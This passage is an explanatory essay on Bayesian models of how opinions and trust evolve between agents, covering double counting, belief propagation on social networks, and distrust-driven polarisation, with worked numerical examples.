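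In log-odds, Ben's posterior is his prior plus the evidence from his latest observation. If Ann's prior rests on the same past information as his, adding his posterior to hers counts that information twice. Suppose a radio report has left both of them at 55% on some claim, or log-odds of 0.2. If each treats the other's opinion as new evidence, their log-odds double every round, and after five rounds both are at 99.8% based on one report.

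Double-counted opinions can also outweigh new evidence. Çatal and colleagues started four agents with the same strong, mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. All four eventually went there and saw nothing, but they kept believing the object was there. An agent's sensor detects the object 80% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it is not, so seeing nothing lowers the log-odds by only 1.39. If each agent starts at log-odds of 3 (95%), the other three add 9 to its log-odds in a single round.

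Çatal and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to send only its likelihood (the observation term). An agent that has seen nothing new then has nothing to add, so Ann and Ben would stay at 55%. Both problems disappeared when the agents did this, and their confidence matched their evidence better. However, across all the combinations of starting positions and object locations, they found the object only about as often as agents who shared their posteriors. Both groups did better than agents who did not communicate.

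This remedy is easy for a program that stores its observations separately. It is harder for Ann, who may not remember how much of her view about the bridge comes from the building site and how much from talking to Ben. It also fails if both of them saw the same thing, because their two reports then describe a single observation and should count only once.

### Loops

In belief propagation, a standard algorithm for probabilistic inference, Ben subtracts whatever Ann last told him from his current opinion and sends her the rest. He does not need to remember where his opinion came from. Between two agents, this completely prevents either one's information from coming back to them as if it were new. If Ann and Ben each take the other's evidence at face value and replace old messages with new ones, they reach 62% and stay there.

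Subtracting what the other agent said directly doesn't prevent double counting when the two agents have a friend in common. Suppose Ann, Ben and Susan all talk to each other, with w = 0.5. Ben's evidence goes to Susan at half weight, from Susan to Ann at a quarter, and from Ann back to Ben at an eighth. Ann has subtracted what Ben told her directly, but not what reached her through Susan. The same happens in the other direction, so Ben hears a quarter of his own evidence again, and it then goes round once more. In a dense network there are so many of these loops that the returning evidence can outweigh the original.

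Bouttier, Leclercq and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks*. They proposed a corrected algorithm called circular belief propagation:

Ben's message to Ann = f(Ben's belief − α × Ann's last message to Ben)

Ben's belief = κ × (his own evidence + all incoming messages)

The function f shrinks a message according to how much the two people trust each other, and limits its size no matter how sure the sender is. When κ = 1, people broadcast their opinions if α = 0, and the model is ordinary belief propagation if α = 1. The corrected version subtracts more than one copy of Ann's message, because copies also arrive through mutual friends, and scales down the total for people whose incoming messages overlap. It learns α and κ for each network by running on meaningless evidence and adjusting them until incoming and outgoing messages are no longer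 correlated.

In networks of 10 agents, Bouttier and colleagues could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Ordinary belief propagation pushed opinions towards 0% or 100%, while the corrected version stayed close to the correct probabilities. They then gave networks of 200 agents weak random evidence that favoured neither side. Under ordinary belief propagation, most agents became at least 99% sure. In some runs they all ended on the same side, and in others they split into opposed clusters.

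The split is surprising because every link in these networks is trusting, and a trusting pair cannot polarise. The likely reason is the cap on f. In the pair model above, an agent's influence grows without limit as it becomes more certain, so one side always wins. With a cap, even a completely certain friend has limited influence, so two clusters with many links inside them and few between them can keep opposing opinions.

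Bouttier and colleagues also simulated opinions on the friendship structure of two real networks, one from Facebook with 3,959 people and 84,243 links, and one from Twitter with 81,306 people and 1.34 million links. On both, ordinary belief propagation produced opposed clusters from meaningless evidence, and the people with the most connections became the most extreme. The corrected algorithm kept opinions moderate.

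Moderation is easy to achieve, since setting κ to zero would keep everybody at 50%. Bouttier and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which the evidence slightly favoured one answer and reached only a few people. The corrected algorithm brought more people to the favoured side than ordinary belief propagation did, although neither did as well as an observer who added up all the evidence. People on the wrong side were as sure as those on the right side under ordinary belief propagation, but became less sure as evidence accumulated under the corrected algorithm.

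These results show that loops are enough to produce extreme opinions among agents with no bias and no distrust. They do not show that loops cause extremism on Facebook, because real people may not communicate as these agents do. Bouttier and colleagues kept trust fixed and positive, and expect active distrust to make polarisation worse. People cannot calculate an α for each friend, as the algorithm requires, so the researchers suggest that platforms could show users how polarised their surroundings are or rank posts by how unpredictable they are for the reader.

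### Remedies when the overlap is unknown

The simplest remedy is to collect opinions before anybody talks. Rahimian and Jadbabaie cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to take each person's judgement privately, which leaves nothing to count twice unless people's original evidence overlaps. Once a discussion has started, somebody has to work out who influenced whom. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give this job to the administrator of a review site, who must know who read whom and can remove the repeated information exactly if that pattern meets certain conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test for groups of language models, which is to check whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages, and to give its vote less weight if so.

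Ann could also use a rule under which combining two identical opinions gives the same opinion back, such as averaging log-odds. Averaging can never take her beyond the more extreme of the two opinions, but it also doesn't raise her confidence when she and Ben agree because of independent evidence. If they are both at 70% for unrelated reasons, they should move to 84%, but averaging leaves them at 70%.

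Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this effect in language models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each model judged a yes-or-no question from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Shao and colleagues varied how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they are copies.

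They then told the models to count each source only once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were typically about 20 percentage points from the correct probability. Without the instruction, their answers had been almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave worse answers with the instruction when the reports were independent and better answers when they were copies.

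## The view that distrust turns disagreement into support

Double counting moves Ann and Ben to the same extreme as long as each gives the other's opinion some positive weight. They move to opposite extremes if Ann treats Ben's "no" as a reason to believe yes, and Ben treats her "yes" as a reason to believe no. According to the distrust account, this is the right response to someone who is wrong more often than right.

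### Jaynes's three viewers

The physicist E. T. Jaynes pointed out that people who watch the news do not learn that something happened. They learn that a reporter claims it happened, and what they should conclude depends on what they think of the reporter. Besides A and C, his example of Mr N's announcement about a drug has a third viewer, B, who already doubted that the drug was safe. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* sets out the calculations for all three, who agree that Mr N would certainly call an unsafe drug unsafe:

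| Viewer | Probability that the drug is safe, before | Chance that Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Probability that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 90% |

The announcement multiplies each viewer's odds on safety by the chance in the third column. A's odds drop from 9 to 0.09, while C's drop only from 9 to 8.91. A and B started 80 percentage points apart and end 5 apart.

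C thinks that Mr N would call the drug unsafe whatever the facts were, not that Mr N is usually wrong, so C learns almost nothing from the announcement. None of the viewers becomes more confident that the drug is safe. A commenter on *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* asks why people would ever update in opposite directions.

In a passage reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009), Jaynes wrote that a claim has the opposite effect from the one intended if the listener already thought deception more likely than the claim. He had in mind an experiment on telepathy in which a Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when luck would give about 7,420. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* gives the example of a sceptic who assigns telepathy a probability of one in a million and a faulty experiment a probability of 10%. The result rules out luck, so the sceptic becomes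 almost certain that the experiment was faulty. But the probability of telepathy also rises, to one in 100,000, because the result does not change the odds between the two remaining explanations.

One reader of the blog post argued that even a known liar's claim should never make the listener less confident that it is true. A liar is still slightly more likely to make the claim if it is true, because false claims carry a risk of exposure. This seems right about people who say whatever helps their side, but not about people who want the listener to make a mistake. Suppose Ann runs a football club and is 70% sure that she should keep her striker, and a rival club's manager advises her to sell him. If the manager would give this advice 60% of the time when selling would hurt her and 30% of the time when it would help her, the advice doubles her odds that keeping him is right, and she should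 now be 82% sure.

### The Laputa model

The simulation program Laputa allows for speakers like the rival manager, and Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, explains how. Ann's trust function is the spread of her belief over how often Ben is right. To keep things simple, suppose she considers only two rates. She thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben is right 80% of the time, and a 70% chance that he is right 20% of the time. (Laputa uses smooth curves.) The expected value of the function, t, is the probability she gives to his next statement being right:

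t = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the claim is true, she expects Ben to say "yes" with probability t. If it is false, she expects a "yes" with probability 1 − t. Bayes' rule then gives:

after a "yes", new odds = old odds × t/(1 − t)

after a "no", new odds = old odds × (1 − t)/t

If t is 0.5, neither answer changes her opinion. If t is below 0.5, a "no" raises her odds. With t at 0.38, it multiplies them by 0.62/0.38, or 1.63.

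The formulas assume that Ben is as likely to be right when the claim is true as when it is false. The assumption fails for Mr N, because viewer C thinks he is right about every unsafe drug but only 1% of safe ones. Olsson notes that the assumption simplifies the calculations and that a modeller can relax it.

Now suppose that Ann is at 70%, Ben keeps saying "no", and t stays fixed:

| "No"s heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
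|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, with t = 0.38 | 70% | 79% | 86% | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Ann, with t = 0.62 | 70% | 59% | 47% | 35% | 25% | 17% |

Ann changes sides after two messages if she trusts Ben, but becomes surer with each message if she distrusts him. If Ben starts at 30% and distrusts Ann equally, his opinion mirrors the first row and reaches 4% after five messages.

Each "no" adds 0.49 to the log-odds of Ann's opinion, however sure she already is. Much milder distrust also makes her surer, but more slowly. With t at 0.49, each "no" adds only 0.04, and she needs 94 instead of 8 to reach 99%.

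The reversal is easiest to see from the change in Ann's probability, c, after a "yes":

change in c = c(1 − c)(2t − 1)/(the probability she gave to hearing "yes")

Everything here is positive except 2t − 1, which is negative when t is below one half. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* derives its learning rule differently, for simulated agents that answer many questions using adjustable weights. An agent's shift under that rule also contains a factor that changes sign when the agent thinks the speaker is more likely to mislead than to inform.

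### What one message does

A message in Laputa changes trust as well as opinion. It is "expected" if the listener already gave its content a probability above one half, and "surprising" if the listener gave it less than that. Olsson lists the nine possible combinations:

| | Expected message | Listener at 50% | Surprising message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted speaker** | Surer of own opinion; trust rises | Moves towards the message; trust unchanged | Less sure of own opinion; trust falls |
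| **Speaker neither trusted nor distrusted** | Opinion unchanged; trust rises | Nothing changes | Opinion unchanged; trust falls |
| **Distrusted speaker** | Less sure of own opinion; trust rises | Moves away from the message; trust unchanged | Surer of own opinion; trust falls |

Ann and Ben are in the bottom right cell. Each "no" makes Ann surer that the bridge will open on schedule and lowers her trust in Ben, so she takes his next "no" as even stronger evidence for her view. In the bottom left cell, somebody Ann distrusts agrees with her, which makes her less sure of her opinion and a little more trusting of the speaker.

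Trust depends only on whether the message fits the listener's opinion. Ann therefore comes to distrust people who keep disagreeing with her, even if she trusted them at first, unless she changes her mind before that happens.

### Two people who start on the same side

Distrust can also separate people who begin by agreeing. Olsson simulated two inquirers who both leaned towards a claim p, and gave each an expected trust of 0.38 in the other. Agents in Laputa speak only when they are sure enough, and here the threshold of assertion was 0.58. An inquirer therefore argued for p at 58% or above, argued against it at 42% or below, and otherwise kept quiet. The simulation went like this:

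1. Both inquirers argued for p, because both were above the threshold.
2. Each distrusted the other, so each took the other's argument as evidence against p and became less sure of it.
3. The first inquirer was still above the threshold and argued for p again.
4. The second inquirer took this as more evidence against p, became fairly confident that p was false, and began to argue against it.
5. The first inquirer took these arguments as evidence for p.
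6. They carried on until the first was certain of p and the second was certain of the opposite. Their trust in each other kept falling, because each kept hearing surprising messages from somebody they distrusted.

A simplified version follows the same course. Suppose Ann starts at 75% and Ben at 65%, they speak at the same time, they hear every message, and t stays at 0.38:

| Round | Ann's opinion | Ann's statement | Ben's opinion | Ben's statement |
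|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | yes | 65% | yes |
| 2 | 65% | yes | 53% | none |
| 3 | 65% | yes | 41% | no |
| 4 | 75% | yes | 30% | no |
| 5 | 83% | yes | 21% | no |
| 6 | 89% | yes | 14% | no |

Ben becomes confident that the claim is false, although his only evidence against it is that Ann supports it. This happens because he started 10 points less sure than Ann. If both had started at 75%, both would have dropped to 65% and then 53%, and neither would have spoken again. Chance could also separate them. In Olsson's simulation, one inquirer had a 94% chance of hearing each message and the other had 88%.

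### Trust, lies and calibration

Olsson then varied whether the agents trusted each other and whether they told the truth. Liars in Laputa have a threshold of assertion below one half, so they argue for p only if they think it sufficiently unlikely. Everybody began by leaning towards p, and the results were:

| | Agents trust each other | Agents distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents tell the truth** | Same extreme | Opposite extremes |
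| **Agents lie** | Opposite extremes | Same extreme |

(In this paper, Olsson uses "polarization" for the first outcome, meaning group polarisation, and "divergence" for the second.)

He generated 1,000 groups of trusting and truthful agents and let them argue for ten rounds with no outside evidence. Almost all the agents ended up nearly certain of p. In a pair with similar settings, the agents also trusted each other more and more.

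Lying and distrust cancel out. If Ben says the opposite of what he thinks, and Ann assumes that the opposite of what he says is probably true, his statements move her towards his real opinion. When t is 0.38, a lying "no" multiplies her odds by 1.63, as an honest "yes" would if t were 0.62. The four cases therefore reduce to two, one in which listeners interpret speakers correctly and one in which they get them backwards.

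Olsson calls a group socially calibrated if its members' trust in each other matches how trustworthy they are. Members of calibrated groups move to the same extreme, while uncalibrated groups typically split into two camps that distrust each other, one believing the truth and the other the falsehood. The evidence for the split is somewhat informal. Laputa pools everyone's final opinions when it simulates many groups, so Olsson had to rely partly on individual groups displayed on screen.

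Agents who are calibrated in this sense can still be wrong. The trusting, truthful agents became nearly certain without any new evidence, and they would have become equally certain of a false claim had they leaned towards it. Miscalibrated agents can also become calibrated over time. Ann had no good reason to distrust Ben when they both believed p, but if p is true, Ben is wrong every time he speaks from round 3 onwards, so her distrust becomes accurate.

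### Usually wrong or merely random

A person can distrust a source without expecting it to be wrong. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* models a reliable source as always right and an unreliable one as a randomiser, which supports the claim with the same probability *a* whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose Ann gives Ben a 40% chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5. If the claim is true, the probability that he says "no" is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If it is false, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. His "no" multiplies her odds on the claim by 0.43. If she gives him a 1% chance of being reliable, the factor is 0.98. The factor gets closer to 1 as her trust falls, but never goes above it. Henderson and Gebharter conclude that a single report cannot polarise two people about the claim, whatever they think of the source, since both must move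 in the same direction.

A single report can still polarise the two agents about its source. If a is 0.5, an agent who thinks the claim is 80% likely will trust the source more for supporting it, and an agent who thinks it is 20% likely will trust the source less.

Trust in different sources can also separate opinions when the evidence is mixed. Henderson and Gebharter use the example of two jurors, Alice and Bob, who see a police report that points to the defendant's guilt and a forensic report that points to innocence. Suppose Alice thinks the police report is 60% likely to be reliable and the forensic report 40%, while Bob thinks the reverse. An unreliable source points to guilt 40% of the time. The police report then multiplies Alice's odds on guilt by 4.75, and the forensic report divides them by 2.11. For Bob, the two numbers are 2.67 and 3.5:

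| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 87% |
| Bob | 25% | 20% |

If they swap their starting opinions but still trust the same reports, Alice goes from 25% to 43% and Bob from 75% to 70%, so they converge. Their starting opinions do not affect which way they move. Whether they polarise depends on whether the juror who trusts the police more happens to be the one who already leaned towards guilt. If every combination of trust is equally likely, two conflicting reports polarise a pair at most a quarter of the time, and adding more reports does not raise this limit.

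Henderson and Gebharter doubt that this explains the best-known laboratory study of polarisation, in which people read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. The two studies looked alike, so participants had no obvious reason to trust one more than the other beforehand. Henderson and Gebharter think the mechanism is more likely to matter for news, where people have favourite sources.

When Ann and Ben talk only to each other, they have no third party to disagree about. If each treats the other as a possible randomiser, a "no" can only lower Ann's probability and a "yes" can only raise Ben's. The distrust account therefore needs Laputa's stronger kind of distrust, in which each thinks the other is more likely to be wrong than right. An honest person who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and doing worse takes either a motive to mislead or systematic error.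 People may believe this of political opponents, but it is a much more serious accusation than calling somebody unreliable.

### Repetition and independence

Ann went from 70% to 96% only because she treated each of Ben's five "no"s as fresh evidence. If the last four just repeated the first, she should have stopped at 79%. Olsson accepts that it is counterintuitive for an agent to become surer whenever somebody repeats an opinion, so he proposes that each message in Laputa represents a new argument. In support, he cites experiments in which people did not change their position after hearing arguments they already knew.

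This interpretation deals with repetition but fits awkwardly with distrust. Ann can check an argument for herself, so it would be strange if a good new argument for a claim counted against that claim just because Ben made it.

Laputa also treats different speakers' statements as independent. Olsson concedes that agents' opinions become increasingly dependent as they influence each other, but he defends the assumption as a useful simplification and as what real people tend to assume unless they have a reason not to. In the two-inquirer simulation, however, the second inquirer argues against p because the first argued for it, so when the first takes this as support, she counts her own opinion again. Distrust makes the two inquirers' opinions move in opposite directions, but much of their certainty comes from this double counting.

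Laputa also simplifies by treating Ann's opinion of the claim and her opinion of Ben as independent at every step. After several "no"s, she should connect them, because either Ben is usually right and the claim is false, or Ben is usually wrong and the claim is true. With the two-rate trust function above, the first possibility starts with a probability of 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and the second with 49% (0.7 × 0.7). More "no"s make other combinations less likely but do not change the ratio between these two. If Ann kept track of the connection, her confidence in the claim would never go above about 84%, even if every "no" were fresh evidence. She could reach 96% only if she were much surer of how often Ben is wrong.

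The same ambiguity can lead people to distrust their own evidence. Olsson describes an inquirer whose investigations always give the right answer, but who starts out thinking p is unlikely and whose trust in her investigations is fairly easily shaken. She can come to distrust them, take each correct result as evidence for the wrong answer, and become more and more convinced that p is false.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* repeats an earlier criticism that the model includes sources that are systematically wrong but gives agents no way to recognise them without prior knowledge. It calls this the "Cartesian Demon" problem, after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. Ann would get the same messages from Ben if a claim were true and he were always right as if it were false and he were always wrong. To tell these cases apart, she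 would need to know how he did on other questions whose answers she had learned independently.

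## How initial confidence and initial trust decide the outcome

When Ben keeps disagreeing with Ann, she can doubt the claim or doubt Ben. In Martins's model, she does some of both after every message. Whether she ends up mainly doubting the claim or mainly doubting Ben depends on how confident she was in the claim and how much she trusted Ben at the start.

### Two updates from one message

Let p be the probability Ann gives to the claim. As before, τ is her trust in Ben, who is right with probability α if he is trustworthy and μ if he is useless. When he says "no", Martins's two rules, written in odds, are:

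new odds on the claim = old odds × [τ(1 − α) + (1 − τ)(1 − μ)] / [τα + (1 − τ)μ]

new odds on Ben being trustworthy = old odds × [p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α] / [p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)μ]

The numerator of the first fraction is the probability that Ann hears "no" if the claim is true. Ben is then wrong, with probability 1 − α if he is trustworthy and 1 − μ if he is useless, and Ann weights these two probabilities by her trust in him. The denominator is the probability that she hears "no" if the claim is false, when Ben is right.

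The second fraction compares how likely a trustworthy Ben and a useless Ben are to say "no". The top adds the probability that the claim is true and a trustworthy Ben gets it wrong to the probability that it is false and he gets it right, using Ann's opinion to weight the two cases. The bottom is the same sum for a useless Ben. If Ben says "yes", α swaps places with 1 − α in both rules, and μ with 1 − μ.

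Suppose Ann is 80% confident in the claim, her trust in Ben is 60%, α is 0.7 and μ is 0.3. For her, the probability that Ben says "no" is 46% if the claim is true and 54% if it is false, so a "no" lowers her odds on the claim from 4 to 3.41, or 77%. A trustworthy Ben would say "no" 38% of the time and an untrustworthy one 62%, so her odds that he is trustworthy fall from 1.5 to 0.92, or 48%. One "no" therefore lowers her confidence in the claim by 3 points and her trust in Ben by 12.

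Ann also reaches 77% if she considers the two possibilities about Ben separately. If she knew he was trustworthy, his "no" would take her to 63%. If she knew he was useless, it would take her to 90%. Her new trust in him is 48%, so the weighted average is 0.48 × 63% + 0.52 × 90%, or about 77%.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, found that this mixture follows from fairly weak assumptions. They took the properties of an ideal Bayesian who takes information at face value and dropped the requirement that only the relative likelihoods of a message matter, not how rare it is. An agent with the remaining properties must behave as though the stated source of the message might not be the real one, and must shift weight towards whichever explanation made the message more likely. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable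 that the reader suspects a scam. The theorem does not quite cover Ann, because it needs at least four possible states of the world and concerns a single message, but it suggests that Martins's first rule is more than a convenient guess.

### The dividing line

The model is simplest when a useless speaker is wrong exactly as often as a trustworthy one is right, so that μ = 1 − α. The probability that Ben's next statement is right is then

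τα + (1 − τ)(1 − α) = ½ + ½(2α − 1)(2τ − 1)

Call the product on the right x, so x = (2α − 1)(2τ − 1). A "no" multiplies Ann's odds on the claim by (1 − x)/(1 + x). The logarithm of (1 + x)/(1 − x) is 2 artanh(x), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that is close to x itself when x is small. The second rule simplifies in the same way, with p in place of τ. When Ann hears "no":

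fall in the log-odds of her opinion = 2 artanh[(2α − 1)(2τ − 1)]

fall in the log-odds of her trust = 2 artanh[(2α − 1)(2p − 1)]

The two formulas are the same with p and τ swapped, so how far Ann's opinion falls depends on her trust, and vice versa. If her opinion is 80% and her trust is 60%, the log-odds of her opinion fall by 0.16 and those of her trust by 0.49. Once her trust is below 50%, the fall in her opinion is negative, so each "no" raises it. Martins calls such a listener a local contrarian.

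If p is larger than τ, trust falls by more than opinion does, which widens the gap between them, so that trust falls by even more relative to opinion next time. If τ is larger than p, the same thing happens the other way round. The line p = τ therefore separates two outcomes. The table follows two listeners on either side of it, both with α = 0.7, as Ben says "no" again and again:

| "No"s heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
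|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer than trusting: opinion | 80% | 77% | 78% | 81% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| Surer than trusting: trust | 60% | 48% | 37% | 27% | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| More trusting than sure: opinion | 60% | 48% | 37% | 27% | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| More trusting than sure: trust | 80% | 77% | 78% | 81% | 86% | 91% | 95% |

The first listener started out trusting Ben. His first "no" makes her slightly less confident, but it also lowers her trust in him below 50%, so every later "no" makes her more confident in her original view. The second listener changes sides after one message and then takes the rest as confirmation. It would be hard to predict from their first replies alone how differently they end up, since both at first become less sure of their original views.

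A listener whose opinion and trust are exactly equal does neither. If Ann's are both 70%, they fall together to 63%, 58% and 55%, and approach 50% without reaching it. But this balance is unstable, and the slightest difference between the two numbers will eventually lead her to one of the two outcomes.

α affects only how quickly the opinions change. With α = 0.9, the listener who starts with 80% confidence and 60% trust passes 99% confidence at the fifth "no" instead of the ninth, but the dividing line is still p = τ.

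More generally, for any mixture of "yes" and "no" messages, Ann's opinion and her trust can't both cross 50%, because whichever starts further from 50% never crosses it. A message shifts the log-odds of her opinion by less than the log-odds of her trust, because the factor 2α − 1 is below 1. If her opinion is further from 50% than her trust is, the shift is too small to move her opinion across 50%. The two shifts also differ by less than the two log-odds do, so the number that started further from 50% stays further from it. If Ann starts out surer of the claim than of Ben, she can therefore change her mind about Ben any number of times but never about the claim, and the reverse holds if she starts out surer of Ben.

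### Why the line falls where it does

As in Laputa, a long run of "no"s leaves Ann with two explanations. Either the claim is true and Ben is useless, or the claim is false and Ben is trustworthy. She initially gave the first a probability of p(1 − τ) and the second (1 − p)τ. The first is larger exactly when p is larger than τ, so the dividing line is p = τ, where she initially found the two explanations equally likely.

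Like Laputa, Martins's rules treat Ann's opinion and her trust as unrelated, which is a simplification. If Ann started from 80% and 60% but kept track of the connection, she would give the first explanation 32% and the second 12%, so her opinion would settle at 0.32/0.44, or 73%. That is still above 50%, as in the table, but below the 80% she started with. In general, such an Ann ends up surer than she began only if her initial trust was below 50%. The listener in the table passes 95% because she takes each "no" as new evidence about Ben, then uses her reduced trust to reinterpret the next "no", without remembering that her own opinion reduced that trust.

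One "yes" and one "no" from the same speaker should cancel in either order, but Martins observes that they do not cancel exactly under his rules, which is a side effect of the shortcut. Starting from 80% and 60% with α = 0.7, three "no"s followed by three "yes"es leave Ann at 71%, and the reverse order leaves her at 73%. She should be back at 80% in both cases. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* describes the same problem in Olsson's rules and calls agents who use them naive Bayesians. It also notes that agents with fixed trust do return to their old opinion after one message in each direction.

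Like Laputa's, the rules count every "no" as new evidence. In the CODA model ("continuous opinions and discrete actions"), trust is fixed and each "no" always lowers the log-odds by the same amount. Martins (2023) says in *Memory CODA* that agents in this model reinforce each other until their opinions are unrealistically extreme, and he tries to fix this by extending the model so that agents remember their neighbours' earlier opinions.

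### Three pairs

So far Ben has said "no" regardless of what Ann said. Now he listens to her and updates by the same rules. Martins warns that a diagram of single updates does not clearly show what a whole population will do, but a pair is simple enough to work out. Ann starts on the "yes" side and Ben on the "no" side. In each round Ben states his side, Ann updates and states hers, and Ben updates. As before, α is 0.7 and μ is 0.3.

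In the first pair, both are surer than trusting. Ann is at 80% and Ben at 20%, and each has a trust of 60%. In the second, both are more trusting than sure, at 60% and 40% with a trust of 80%. In the third, Ann comes from the first pair and Ben from the second. The table shows the probability each gives to the claim:

| Round | Both surer: Ann | Both surer: Ben | Both more trusting: Ann | Both more trusting: Ben | One of each: Ann (surer) | One of each: Ben (more trusting) |
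|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 48% | 29% | 77% | 52% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% | 37% | 19% | 77% | 63% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 27% | 12% | 79% | 73% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 11% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

**If both agents start with more confidence than trust**, neither ever changes sides, so each hears only disagreement and follows the same course as the first listener above. They move slightly closer together in the first round, but after three rounds they are further apart than when they began. They end at opposite extremes, each sure that the other is useless. This can happen without mutual distrust at the start. In *Opinion Dynamics Theory for Analysis of Consensus Formation and Division of Opinion (2018)*, by contrast, trust is a fixed coefficient that can be positive or negative, and the two agents who never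 agree distrust each other from the beginning.

**When both agents are more trusting than sure**, the order of speaking can decide what they end up believing. If Ben speaks first, his "no" takes Ann to 48%, so she replies "no". Because Ben trusts her, her agreement makes him surer of his opinion and increases his trust in her. Both head for 0%. If Ann speaks first, the numbers are mirrored and both head for 100%. The order matters this much only because they are evenly matched. Had Ben started at 35%, Ann's opening "yes" would have moved him to 47%, and he would still have said "no". Ann would then have changed sides, and both would have headed for 0% whoever spoke first.

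In this case, Ann's initial opinion is further from 50% than her trust in Ben, while Ben's trust in Ann is further from 50% than his opinion. Ann's first "yes" moves Ben to 52%, so he joins her side. By then her trust in him has fallen to 48%, so his first "yes" makes her very slightly less sure of the claim. But she expected a good judge to say "yes", so it also raises her trust to 59%, and from then on they reinforce each other. They both finish at Ann's extreme, and would do so even if she spoke first. Ann wins because of these starting values, whether or not she is right.

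The last of these is a little like the averaging pair with one stubborn agent, except that Ann ends up more extreme than she began instead of returning to her first opinion.

An agent can also be surer of its distrust than of its opinion. Two such agents move apart immediately if they start on opposite sides. They can also separate after starting on the same side, as Olsson's two inquirers did in Laputa. With α = 0.7, the inquirers' expected trust of 0.38 corresponds to a τ of 20%, which is further from 50% than either of their opinions (75% and 65%). Their agreement was therefore bound to weaken their opinions before it could raise their trust.

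When one agent firmly distrusts the other but is firmly trusted in return, the trusting agent keeps following the distrustful one from one side to the other. Suppose Ann is at 55% with a trust of 20%, and Ben is at 40% with a trust of 80%. He speaks first in each round. His "no" raises her to 67%, and her "yes" raises him to 52%. Because he now agrees with her, her confidence drops to 54% and then 44%, so she switches to "no", and he does the same a round later. They cannot settle at any extreme, because Ann moves away from whatever opinion Ben states, even when they agree, while Ben moves toward hers.

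### Speaking at once

If Ann and Ben speak at the same time, nothing important changes for the first and third pairs. Two agents who are more confident than trusting never change sides, so the timing doesn't affect what they say. When Ann is more confident and Ben more trusting, he still switches to her side after one round.

The result is different for the two who trust each other more than they trust their own opinions. Each persuades the other, so after one round they have swapped sides, with Ann at 48% and Ben at 52%. In the next round they swap back. With fixed trust, such a pair would keep swapping forever without losing confidence. Here their trust falls because they disagree in every round. After ten rounds Ann is at 55% and Ben at 45%, and each one's trust has dropped from 80% to 65%. If they continue, all four numbers drift towards 50%, and each concludes that it is impossible to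 judge either the claim or the other person.

This stalemate requires an almost perfect balance. If Ben starts at 35% instead of 40%, he is at 47% after the first round and Ann is at 48%. Both then say "no" and move towards 0% together.

### When the types are not mirror images

Everything so far assumes that a useless speaker is wrong as often as a trustworthy one is right. Martins also plots cases in which one type is closer to a coin flip than the other, and the more informative type then has more effect. Ann takes a "no" as support for her view only if

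τ < (½ − μ)/(α − μ)

This threshold is 29% when α = 0.75 and μ = 0.4, and 71% when α = 0.6 and μ = 0.25. But whatever the values of α and μ, Ann's trust falls whenever she hears disagreement while her confidence is above 50%.

If Ann starts with an opinion of 70% and a trust of 60%, she never changes sides in the symmetric case. With α = 0.75 and μ = 0.4, however, three "no"s lower her opinion to 60%, 51% and then 44%. Her trust falls to 49%, but she still follows Ben because she thinks that a trustworthy Ben is usually right and a useless one is only a little worse than a coin flip. The opposite can happen when α and μ are both lower. If Ann starts with an opinion of 60% and a trust of 70%, she changes sides after two "no"s when α = 0.7 and μ = 0.3. With α = 0.6 and μ = 0.25, the first "no" makes her slightly surer of her own opinion, although she thinks Ben is probably trustworthy. She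 expects a trustworthy Ben to be right only 60% of the time and a useless one to be wrong 75% of the time, so she gives his next statement a 49.5% chance of being right.

At μ = 0.5, a useless speaker answers at random, like a coin flip, and the threshold is zero. Henderson and Gebharter treat unreliability the same way, except that their reliable source never makes a mistake. No message can push Ann away from what Ben says, but she can still stop listening. Suppose she starts at 95%, her trust is 30% and α is 0.7. Each "no" lowers both her opinion and her trust, so the next one has less effect. After infinitely many "no"s, she would settle at about 89%. If Ben starts as her mirror image, he would settle at about 11%, so they would still disagree, but both would be more moderate.

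In Martins's simulated populations, low initial trust or extreme initial opinions also make division more likely. People's beliefs about how untrustworthy sources behave may matter as much, but they are harder to observe. Ann's answer to a survey question about how much she trusts Ben would not show whether she thinks an untrustworthy person guesses or misleads.

### The same trade-off in a learning rule for neural networks

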